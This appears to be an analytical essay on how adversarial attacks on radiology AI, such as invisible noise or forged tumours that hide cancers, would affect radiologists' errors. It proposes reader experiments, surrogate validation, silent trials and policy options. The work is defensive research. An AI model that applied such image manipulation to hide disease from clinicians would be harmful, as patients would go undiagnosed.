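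Taib's figures are imprecise because there were only 14 cancers per reader, so the medians of 71% and 39% amount to 10 and 5.5 cancers. They may also understate the loss, because 40 of the 60 women in the test had cancer, and readers probably search less hard in a screening clinic, where cancer is rare.

### A warning from older software

The history of computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms shows how badly reader tests can predict clinical practice. CAD is an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots without judging them. The FDA approved the first CAD system for mammograms in 1998. By 2008, American radiologists were using CAD on 74% of mammograms, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

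Tests had made CAD look useful. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, from 2003, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women who developed cancer before their next screening. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, but they also recalled 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. Part of the gain may therefore have come simply from recalling more women.

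The gain disappeared in practice. A 2007 study by Fenton, Taplin and colleagues covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced CAD. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without breast cancer. Biopsies rose by 19.7% and cancer detection did not change, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*.

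Some of those facilities were still learning to use the software, so later results might have been better. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 newer, digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Sensitivity and specificity were no different, although radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early form of breast cancer, with CAD (The ASCO Post, *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*). One author's institute, Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, warned in *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) that CAD "may miss cancers".

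Gains in the laboratory can vanish in the clinic, and perhaps losses can too. In the 2003 test, CAD made an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked 82% of the healthy women. It probably failed in the clinic because radiologists who saw that many false marks every day learned to dismiss them, along with some of the true ones. In terms of the rule, a − b was close to zero. Radiologists were getting little from CAD, so an attack that stopped it from marking any cancers would have caused them to miss few additional ones.

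But the history is less reassuring than that, because the false alarms persisted even though the gain vanished, and women at the seven facilities in Fenton's study had more biopsies. Radiologists' software has also improved greatly since then, and it makes fewer false marks, so they have less reason to ignore it. If patients now benefit from AI in ordinary practice, radiologists must be acting on its output, and an attack could take that benefit away.

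### Trials that follow the patients

Patients seem to benefit from AI support. The Swedish MASAI trial is the first completed randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) report its main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a system in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas.

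The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This number is a better guide to injury than accuracy, because each interval cancer occurs in a woman whose screening did not help her. However, some of these cancers grow so fast that nobody could have seen them at the screening.

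| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, which ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported as a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial aimed to show only that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did. The evidence for a rise in sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

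These results give an attacked hospital reason for both reassurance and concern. The carefully supervised system worked safely with one radiologist reading many of the mammograms, but it relied on the AI's score twice, first to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram and then to show them where to look. About half of the interval cancers in each group had grown past 2 cm by the time of diagnosis, which gives some idea of how much a missed tumour can grow in two years.

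EDITH, which should include 660,000 women at about 30 British centres, is about six times as large but has barely begun. In 2025, the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that testing was expected to start that April, but the University of Cambridge did not announce the start, in Cambridgeshire, until 23 November 2026. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that recruitment was under way.

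The trial will test for at least one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, with no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. The specificity lost with CAD at Fenton's facilities was about 15 times that recall limit. The trial team will run its first analysis before counting interval cancers, which it plans to do after a second screening round or more than three years of follow-up. Recruitment should end in November 2028, so complete figures cannot be available before late 2031.

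Neither trial appears to include an attack. Altered scans do not appear in MASAI's published summary or in EDITH's registered outcomes. EDITH will record "AI failure rates", but the registry's examples are mammograms that the software cannot read, such as those of women with breast implants, which two people then read. An attacked mammogram would not count as that kind of failure, because the software would still return an answer.

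The outcomes of such a trial would also not reveal an attack that wasn't part of its design. The AI group in MASAI had about 82 interval cancers among roughly 420 cancers. If someone had secretly altered 1% of the group's scans, and the drop in sensitivity and the 39% were the same as in the example above, radiologists would have missed about one more cancer. That increase would be too small to notice, because the confidence interval for the group's interval cancers runs from about 65 to 102.

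## What clinical study would answer the question

Screening trials don't include attacks, and radiologists rarely take part in attack benchmarks. Researchers would have to measure how many more mistakes radiologists make when someone attacks their software, and repeat this for many models to see whether the increase is larger for models whose accuracy drops more.

Clinical trial researchers would call accuracy under attack a surrogate measure, meaning something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. It is a valid surrogate only if larger drops in accuracy go with larger rises in radiologists' errors across many models and attacks. Drug researchers have faced the same problem for decades, and their methods apply fairly well here.

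### How drug trials test a surrogate

A drug can lower blood pressure within two months, but a fall in strokes may take years to appear. A two-month trial that measures blood pressure is informative about strokes only if treatments that lower blood pressure more also prevent more strokes. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants that found this pattern. Its contrasting example is parathyroid hormone. Patients with very high levels die more often and break more bones, but the trial it quotes had no published data to show that lowering the hormone by the chosen amount helps patients.

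A surrogate needs evidence at two levels, among patients and among treatments. For attacks, the evidence among patients would be that radiologists err more often on scans the software gets wrong, and the experiments with wrong AI advice support this. The evidence among treatments would be that models that lose more accuracy under attack cause radiologists to make more extra errors, which nobody has tested.

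The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* gives its conditions in plain terms. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, the two must be correlated, and the treatment must have no further effect on the outcome once the analysis accounts for the surrogate. If the "treatment" is an attack, the last condition becomes

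P(E | S, attack) = P(E | S, no attack)

where S is the software's output and E is an error by the radiologist.

Accuracy under attack could easily fail this test. A forged tumour misleads the radiologist directly, whatever the software reports. Invisible noise could also break the condition. It can make the software miss obvious tumours as well as faint ones, so a wrong output would mislead radiologists less often than usual. How hard a tumour is to see affects both the software and the radiologist. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* lists ignoring such common causes as one of the weaknesses of Prentice's method. A single trial also rarely has enough patients to test the last condition, according to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*.

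Statisticians therefore usually compare many trials. One version that Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe amounts to fitting a straight line:

θ = α + β·γ + scatter

Here γ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in one trial, and θ is its effect on the outcome. For a perfect surrogate, α is zero, β is nonzero, and every trial falls exactly on the line.

To apply this to attacks, treat each combination of a model and an attack as one trial. Let γ be the drop in the share of cancers the software flags, and θ the rise in the share that radiologists miss. The rule for missed cancers under attack, divided by the number of cancers, gives

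θ = (a − b)·γ

where a and b are the radiologists' sensitivities for cancers that the software does and doesn't mark. The slope is a − b. If this gap were the same for every model and attack, the drop would predict radiologists' misses perfectly. If it varies, the ranking can reverse. A model that loses 60 points of sensitivity, with a gap of 0.19, causes 11 extra misses per 100 cancers. One that loses only 30 points, with a gap of 0.51, causes 15.

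How much variation is too much? Suppose the drops have mean m and variance V, and the gaps have mean μ and variance σ², unrelated to the drops. The share of the variation in θ that the line explains is then

R² = μ²V / (μ²V + σ²(V + m²))

Suppose the drops average 40 points with a standard deviation of 20, and the gap is 0.19 for half the combinations and 0.51 for the other half. The gap then has a mean μ of 0.35 and a standard deviation σ of 0.16, and R² is 0.49, a correlation of 0.70. IQWiG, Germany's institute for assessing treatments, regards a surrogate as highly reliable if the lower 95% limit of the correlation is at least 0.85, and as invalid if that limit is 0.7 or less. The benchmark would fail that standard, even though larger drops would on average mean more missed cancers.

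A study of only a handful of models could not meet the higher standard either. By the usual formula for the uncertainty of a correlation, a study that observed a correlation of 0.95 would need at least 15 combinations of model and attack for the lower confidence limit to reach 0.85, and one that observed 0.90 would need at least 86. Both figures assume that the combinations are independent, but those that share a model would not be fully independent.

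Drug regulators have often accepted surrogates on weaker evidence. Weir and Taylor cite a survey of 194 American cancer-drug authorisations based on surrogates, in which 61% had no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival. In another review, trials that used surrogates reported effects 28% to 48% larger, on average, than trials that measured the outcome itself.

A surrogate that works in one setting may also fail in another. Manyara and colleagues describe a review in which the time until a cancer progresses predicted survival better for some treatments and stages than for others. Evidence from marked mammograms would therefore not validate the benchmark for software that drafts chest X-ray reports. The mammogram data could also show whether another measure, such as the loss of net benefit, predicts radiologists' errors better than the benchmark does. To check any of these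 measures, researchers could leave out one model at a time, fit the line to the rest and see how well it predicts radiologists' errors with the omitted model.

### The reader experiment

The core experiment would have the same radiologists read the same scans under four conditions.

| Scan shown | AI output shown |
|---|---|
| Original | None |
| Original | Calculated from the original scan |
| Attacked | Calculated from the attacked scan |
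| Attacked | None |

θ is the rise in errors from normal to attacked output. Comparing attacked output with unaided reading of the original shows how much worse off patients are than they would be in a hospital without the software. The last condition tests whether the attack changes what a radiologist sees. A separate panel could read that condition, so that the main readers would have only three.

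The panel's pass mark should be set in advance, as it was in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026). In that study, specialists checked whether each lesion had really been removed from the image, and an editing tool would be accepted only if the upper 95% limit on the share of lesions still visible was at most 10%. With 36 images per tool, a single visible lesion would rule a tool out. For a noise attack, the panel would instead confirm that the disease is still there.

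The study needs models whose accuracy drops by widely different amounts under attack, and published attacks already provide such a range. Pal and colleagues tested their own attack and three standard ones on their three atelectasis networks, and the 12 combinations lowered the AUC by 0.01 to 0.40. The fast gradient sign method alone lowered it by 0.02 in one network and 0.29 in another. However, that method left conspicuous noise across the X-rays, which might lead a radiologist to ignore the software. To isolate the effect of the output, researchers could show radiologists the original scan beside the model's output for the attacked scan, though this would be less realistic.

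Each reader should give both a suspicion score and a decision about whether to recall the patient. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* explains that researchers can use the scores to calculate an AUC, while the decisions give sensitivity and specificity at the level of suspicion at which the radiologist would act. The design is otherwise standard, with several readers each interpreting many cases with and without a new technology. The FDA often recommends this standard design, according to *G4 & the balanced metric family*.

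Each existing study covers only part of the experiment. Zhou et al., Pal et al. and Ghosh et al. used attacked images but did not measure how the wrong output changed a reader's diagnosis. Bernstein et al. and the Milan team described by AuntMinnieEurope measured the effect of wrong advice, but they chose the errors themselves. An attack would cause errors on different scans and could change the score by more than the Milan team's single category. None of these studies provides even one data point relating a measured drop in accuracy under attack to the resulting rise in radiologists' errors.

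### How many cancers it would take

Suppose one radiologist reads every cancer twice, with normal and with attacked output. Only the cancers on which the two decisions differ carry information. Let p be the share that the radiologist finds with normal output but misses under attack, and q the share for which the opposite happens. The number of cancers needed is

n = [1.96·√(p + q) + 0.84·√(p + q − (p − q)²)]² / (p − q)²

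The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives it 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If the attack loses 10% of cancers and gains 5%,

n = [1.96 × 0.387 + 0.84 × 0.384]² / 0.0025 ≈ 469

Radiologists may find some cancers during an attack that they missed on another reading, because they do not always give the same answer when they see a scan again. The assumption is close to the result of *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), in which radiologists read the mammograms of 379 women with cancer, first alone and six weeks later with unattacked AI. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found before (10.3%) and found 16 they had missed (4.2%).

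| Cancers lost | Cancers gained | Cancers needed | Consecutive scans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 469 | 78,000 |
| 10.3% | 4.2% | 307 | 51,000 |
| 20% | 5% | 85 | 14,000 |

The last column assumes six cancers per 1,000 screening mammograms. At that rate the study needs 78,000 scans, which is too many for a radiologist to read twice, so researchers have to use a set with a higher proportion of cancers. If half the scans show cancer, 938 are enough.

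One radiologist's results apply only to that radiologist. With r readers and c cases, the uncertainty in the average effect is roughly

variance ≈ V_R/r + V_C/c + V_E/(r·c)

where V_R reflects how much readers differ in their response to the attack, V_C how much cases differ, and V_E everything else. More cases do nothing to reduce the first term. In the simulations in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, doubling the cases halved the error variance but left the variation between readers unchanged.

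Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, used data from a study of tears in the aorta to calculate how many cases a study would need to detect an AUC difference of 0.05 with 80% power. With six readers it would need 170 cases, with five 213, and with three more than 2,000. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for any result meant to apply to radiologists in general. The readers should also vary in experience. In the Milan study, the least experienced readers adopted 41.7% of the altered recommendations when they saw the AI first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced.

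Larger studies than this already exist. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* used 17 readers and 500 cases, half of them malignant. But if each radiologist read 500 cases unaided and with five models, each in normal and attacked form, they would do 5,500 readings. At 72 seconds per reading, a time that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues quote from an earlier study, this would take 110 hours. A rotation that assigned different models to different radiologists would reduce this to three readings per case, or about 30 hours per radiologist. Makino and colleagues used a similar rotation for their blurred mammograms.

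Radiologists would soon stop trusting software that was wrong on nearly every scan, so the team could attack only 5% of the outputs in a session. A radiologist who reads 500 scans would then see 25 attacked cancers, and collecting 469 such readings for one combination of model and attack would take about 19 radiologists. Fifteen combinations would take 285. If attacks typically caused 20% of cancers to be missed, four radiologists per combination would be enough, or 60 in all. These figures are rough, because readings of the same cancer by different people are not independent, and a regression does not need every point to be statistically significant by itself. Recruiting 285 radiologists is not unrealistic, since the chest X-ray experiment on automation neglect recruited 227.

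### What an enriched set does to the readers

Enrichment makes the experiment feasible but probably changes how radiologists read. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues could compare their readers with the radiologists who had read the same mammograms in ordinary screening.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study, half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% |

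The study's readers did not know how common cancer was in the set. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realised that it was very common and began to flag more women. This can't be the whole explanation, because the readers were not the original radiologists and, unlike them, had no earlier mammograms or reports of symptoms. Still, the readers recalled a third of the healthy women, a rate no screening clinic could sustain.

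An attack experiment on such a set could therefore underestimate the harm from hidden cancers, because radiologists who expect cancer in every second woman are less likely to believe a false "normal". It could also miss some of the effect of false alarms, since the readers would already be recalling many healthy women without prompting. To reduce both problems, the team could run part of the experiment with a lower proportion of cancers. At a prevalence of 10%, a set with 469 cancers would contain 4,690 scans, which several readers could share. If the gap a − b widened as cancer became rarer, the team would know in which direction to correct its results, though extrapolating from 10% to 0.6% would still involve some guesswork.

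The same study also shows why ordinary AI errors are a poor substitute for an attack. After seeing the AI's output, the two readers often withdrew flags from scans they had first rated as only mildly suspicious, one on 64 of 215 such scans and the other on 97 of 201. Between them, they withdrew only one flag from scans they had rated "definitely malignant", and that woman was healthy. But the AI presumably marked almost all of the obvious cancers, so it seldom gave the readers a reason to doubt themselves. An attack would give them that reason, so these results don't show that readers would still flag obvious cancers under attack.

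### Moving towards live care

Before showing attacked outputs to anyone in a working hospital, researchers can run the software silently. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines this as testing software in its intended setting without affecting patient care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run in the NHS, where the software analysed chest X-rays but no radiologist or clinician could see its output.

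For an attack study, the hospital would copy each new scan to an isolated computer, alter the copy and run the software on both versions. This would show how far accuracy drops with the hospital's own patients, scanners and decision threshold. It would also show how often radiologists, reporting the scans without AI, found the cancers that the attack hid from the software. That rate would be a best case, because the radiologists wouldn't have seen the software's wrong output. A silent run can't show how they would have reacted to it.

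Silent testing does not yet normally include adversarial attacks. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* calls for stress tests with "adversarial inputs" at this stage, but its examples are severe metal artefacts and unusual anatomy, which make images difficult to read but are not deliberate attacks. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent trials have no formal guidance. The Project CANAIRI group is writing some, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory (Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*).

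The next step would be to plant test cases in a real worklist, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A hospital could take an old scan from a patient whose diagnosis is certain, replace the patient's name with a fictitious one, attach the AI's output under attack, and put the scan in the queue. A radiologist would report it during a normal shift without knowing it was a test.

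The system should hold back the radiologist's report on a planted case before it enters any medical record, then tell the radiologist at once that the case was a test. Otherwise somebody might phone a ward about a patient who doesn't exist. Using old scans would be safer than showing a false output for a current patient and correcting it afterwards, because with an old scan, a failure to hold back the report would waste time but wouldn't hide anyone's cancer. Planted cases also take time from real patients, so the hospital should leave them out of emergency lists and be able to stop them on a busy day. In a department that reads 200 X-rays a day, one planted case per 500 would give 146 a year. If radiologists missed 30% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would be about 7 percentage points either way.

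Researchers could also study unplanned software failures. When the software goes down for a week, they can compare radiologists' reports from before, during and after the outage. This shows how much the software helps, but radiologists know about an outage and may look harder, whereas an attack comes without warning. A faulty update that lowers sensitivity without anyone noticing would resemble an attack more closely. If a supplier installed the update at some hospitals before others, the later ones could serve as a comparison. An outage caused by ransomware would be much less informative, since radiologists may also lose access to earlier scans and patients' notes.

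Even ordinary clinical evaluations of AI devices are rare. HealthDay (2026) reports that an analysis of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three.

### What researchers may not do, and what they should report

The most direct study would randomly assign patients to attacked or normal software and count the injuries, but no ethics committee should approve it, because nobody thinks that a patient might benefit from a falsified reading. Random assignment is acceptable in a drug trial when doctors have some reason to think that either treatment might be better. Researchers can randomise things that might help, such as AI support or a defence against altered scans, but attacks are probably so rare that a trial of a defence would include hardly any.

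The reader experiment therefore validates the benchmark only as a predictor of diagnostic errors. Those errors are a surrogate for injury, and the evidence linking the two has to come from patients whose cancers radiologists missed without any attack.

The experiment raises a different ethical problem for the radiologists, who have to be deceived because false outputs can't mislead someone who knows which ones are false. Bernstein and colleagues hid the purpose of their study from participants and falsely told them that a senior colleague would evaluate their performance. The hospital's ethics board approved the deception.

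A milder approach would tell radiologists beforehand that some outputs may be deliberately wrong, but not which or how many. That respects them more, but it could make them unusually careful, as the warning in *CT-GAN* did for added tumours. The team could randomly give half the readers the warning and measure its effect. For planted cases, a hospital could ask for general consent once, months ahead, so that radiologists are less alert to the warning when the cases appear. The team should also keep individual results from employers, or radiologists would have good reason to refuse.

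Several reporting standards would apply. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, including the benchmark and silent runs. DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies with clinicians, including safety and human factors, according to *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds that studies at this stage should look at automation bias and how often clinicians overrule the software. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. Under CONSORT-AI and its companion for trial protocols, researchers should specify what inputs the software needs, how people interact with it and how the trial handles errors.

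These questions relate to robustness, but a reporting standard only covers how researchers describe what they did. A trial could fully comply with CONSORT-AI without including any altered scans.

The CONSORT-Surrogate checklist would probably do more for the literature on attacks, although Manyara and colleagues wrote it for trials. Authors who follow it state that their main result is a surrogate, name the outcome it stands for, and give the evidence that one predicts the other in that setting, or admit that such evidence is lacking. Researchers who followed it in a paper on attacks would have to state, next to the drop in accuracy, that no study has yet linked such drops to radiologists' errors.

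## What the evidence means for deployment decisions

Hospitals are already using AI and have to make deployment decisions before a study links accuracy under attack to radiologists' errors. In the meantime, regulators could set a minimum accuracy under attack, rely on ordinary security and human review, or require tests of the radiologist and the software together.

### Three policies

A minimum accuracy under attack would be the easiest rule to enforce. The regulator would specify the attack, its strength and the test images, and refuse any product that scored too low. Developers could find and fix weaknesses before any patient depended on the product, which matters because hospitals keep software for years.

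Testing would also be cheap. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (July 2026), Eniolade gave AI agents a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions for a security audit. The agents had to program four tests themselves, combine the results into one score and write a report. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 audits correctly, at less than a dollar per audit. The older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18.

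However, the audited models worked on tables of patient data, and the agents only had to follow instructions to reproduce known answers. The agents might not find a new weakness in a radiology product, and a hospital may not have the model file they would need. The combined score also mixes resistance to altered inputs with privacy and calibration. Eniolade took the score's weights from a companion preprint and did not validate them, so a better score may not mean fewer injured patients.

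The larger cost of a minimum could fall on patients whose scans nobody attacks. In Mouton and colleagues' experiments, training networks to resist attacks made them 2 to 12 points less accurate on clean images. Let c be the accuracy lost on clean scans, g the accuracy gained on attacked scans, and d the share of scans that attackers alter. The training prevents more errors than it causes only if

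d × g > (1 − d) × c, which gives d > c/(c + g)

If resistant training gains 60 points of accuracy on altered scans and loses 2 on clean ones, it is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than 3% of all scans. If they altered one scan in 10,000, the loss on clean scans would have to be less than 0.006 points. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and ignores the benefit for blurred images. But even for Mouton's retinal scans, where resistant training gained 33 points on faulty images and lost 10 on clean ones, about a quarter of the images would have to be faulty for the training to be worthwhile.

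A regulator setting a minimum accuracy under adversarial attack would need evidence that products above that minimum lead to fewer diagnostic errors, and that developers can reach it without making ordinary readings much worse.

The best argument for relying on ordinary security and human review is that hospitals need security anyway, to protect against forged tumours, ransomware and data theft. There is also no publicly confirmed case of someone altering a patient's scan to fool a hospital's AI. But this policy depends on radiologists catching whatever gets past security, and in the experiments with wrong advice they often failed to. To justify it, hospitals would need to know how often altered scans reach the AI and how often radiologists correct its mistakes. Signature checks would help detect altered scans by revealing files that had changed since the scanner signed them, though someone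 would have to rule out legitimate processing. Planted test cases would help measure how often radiologists miss the AI's mistakes.

Testing the radiologist and the software together comes closest to measuring the care patients receive, and it also covers the software's everyday mistakes. It is expensive, because testing one combination of model and attack could take between four and 19 radiologists, and developers keep updating their products. A regulator could require a new reader study only when a developer changes how the output is shown to radiologists. The study would measure the gap a − b, the difference between radiologists' sensitivity for cancers the AI marks and for those it doesn't. After an ordinary update, the developer would repeat only the attack and multiply the new drop in the AI's sensitivity by the gap already measured. This shortcut would need evidence that the gap stays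 fairly stable between versions and that a gap measured in a test also holds in the clinic, which the history of CAD gives reason to doubt.

### What the law requires

None of the American, European or British requirements described here sets a numerical minimum for accuracy under attack.

In the United States, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats, according to the text on FindLaw. It requires the manufacturer to give the FDA a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities after the device is on sale, provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and release updates and patches.

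This wording may not cover a faint change to a scan, because the attacker need not break into the AI, which receives a valid image and processes it as usual. However, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices counts inputs crafted to deceive a model as a cybersecurity threat. The agency's latest security guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (3 February 2026), contains "nonbinding recommendations", so it could not impose a legal minimum by itself. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach for devices that use generative AI.

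Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The requirements explicitly include, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err. The article does not specify how accurate a system must remain under attack. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions automation bias.

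These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I. DI Europe's *Ethical AI*, a report from ECR 2026, describes medical AI as still high-risk and places medical devices in Annex I under the Omnibus proposal, so radiology software should have until August 2028. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Vara's software that clears mammograms on its own, which received its CE mark in September 2026, could therefore be in use for nearly two years, perhaps longer, before Article 15 applies to it. EU medical device law applies in the meantime.

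In the UK, manufacturers must show the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) that an AI device is safe and effective. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) argues that the MHRA should require more evidence for products that are more autonomous or could affect patients more. It describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible". Since October 2024, hospitals have had to keep a list of the software they use to help interpret X-rays and other scans that use ionising radiation, with version numbers and installation dates. If someone discovered a weakness in one version, these lists would show which hospitals had that version.

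### What professional bodies recommend

Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand warn in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or short-staffed. They also warn that patients face higher risks when AI works autonomously. They recommend testing software on the local population before use and monitoring it afterwards. They suggest that a model may need stronger evidence if nobody can explain how it reaches its answers. This could include prospective studies in the kind of setting where hospitals will use it, which is close to testing the radiologist and software together. They also note that openness about how a model works has to be balanced against the risk of malicious attacks.

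The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine published cybersecurity guidelines in 2025, and four of the authors presented them at the society's 2026 meeting. According to Healthcare in Europe, they advise combining physical, technical and administrative safeguards, training staff regularly and monitoring systems continuously. In May 2026, the ACR approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, which calls for an inventory of tools, local testing before deployment and monitoring for safety risks (Awesome Capital's *American College of Radiology issues AI practice parameters* (2026)).

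In October 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists published guidance on fitting AI into reporting, replacing its 2021 edition. The consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, requires the AI's analysis to be ready before a human starts reading. It recommends that trainees interpret the scan before they see the AI's marks, so departments should be able to switch the marks off. The draft does not recommend this for qualified radiologists, although the mammogram experiments found that experienced readers were also misled.

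### Who sees a scan that the AI calls normal

The choice of policy depends largely on who still looks at a scan after the AI has called it normal.

| What the AI does | Who sees a scan it calls normal | Main danger if an attack hides disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts the worklist | A radiologist, but later | Delay in an emergency |
| Marks findings or drafts the report | A radiologist who sees the AI's result | The radiologist accepts the false "normal" |
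| Replaces the second reader of a mammogram | The first radiologist | Nobody catches what the first radiologist missed |
| Decides how many people read a mammogram | One radiologist, who may know the AI's rating | One reader is lost and the other is reassured |
| Reports alone | Nobody | The wrong report stands |

For worklist software, a limit on waiting time would do more to prevent harmful delays than a robustness test. If radiologists read every emergency scan within an hour, no attack on the sorting can delay a reading beyond that.

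Testing radiologists and the software together is most useful when the software marks findings or drafts reports, because the danger then depends on how radiologists respond to a false "normal".

An attack can do less damage when AI replaces only the second reader than when it reports alone, provided the first radiologist reads without seeing its output. Suppose the first radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers and the AI normally flags half of the other 20. An attack on every scan could then make the programme miss at most ten cancers it would otherwise have found. If the AI reported alone and normally found 90, the same attack could make it miss all 90.

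The case for a minimum accuracy under attack is therefore strongest when software reports scans without a radiologist. But a strong attack defeats most ordinary models, so a minimum low enough for developers to meet might not protect patients much. It would be safer to also require that the software clear only scans with a valid digital signature and pass the rest to a radiologist.

Programmes could also have radiologists check a random sample of the mammograms that the software clears. If they read 5% and spotted 71% of the hidden cancers in that sample, each hidden cancer would have a 3.6% chance of discovery. The number of cancers an attacker could hide before the programme had a 95% chance of finding at least one is given by

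1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.71)ⁿ = 0.95, so n ≈ 83

A sample of this size would be much more useful for detecting a fault that affects all patients than for detecting an attack that targets a few.

### When a doctor overrules the AI

Human review is a weaker safeguard if doctors fear the legal consequences of disagreeing with the software. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes experiments with mock juries led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who also led the chest X-ray experiment with invented AI results. The underlying study appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). These are the results for the brain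 bleed:

| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI in the case) | Just over 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |

For the lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found it.

The experiment covered only disagreements in which the AI was right, so the headline about doctors who disagree with AI is too broad. A radiologist who correctly rejects a false alarm does not injure anyone, so there is little to sue over. But radiologists cannot know in advance which alarms are false. If jurors side with the patient 73% of the time instead of 56%, a radiologist who wrongly rejects an alarm is about 30% more likely to lose a case that reaches a jury. Accepting a false alarm is much less legally risky for the doctor, although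 the patient may have needless tests. Bernstein worries that doctors will order more follow-up scans to protect themselves. An attack that raised false alarms could exploit this.

If an attack hides disease, liability should not discourage radiologists from overruling the AI, because a radiologist who finds a tumour that the AI missed has little to fear in court. But jurors were somewhat more lenient towards a radiologist who missed the bleed when the AI had missed it too, and more lenient still when they knew the AI's error rate. Liability may give radiologists slightly less reason to search a scan that the AI has called normal. Neither case involved a tampered scan, so it is unclear how jurors would treat a doctor deceived by an attack.

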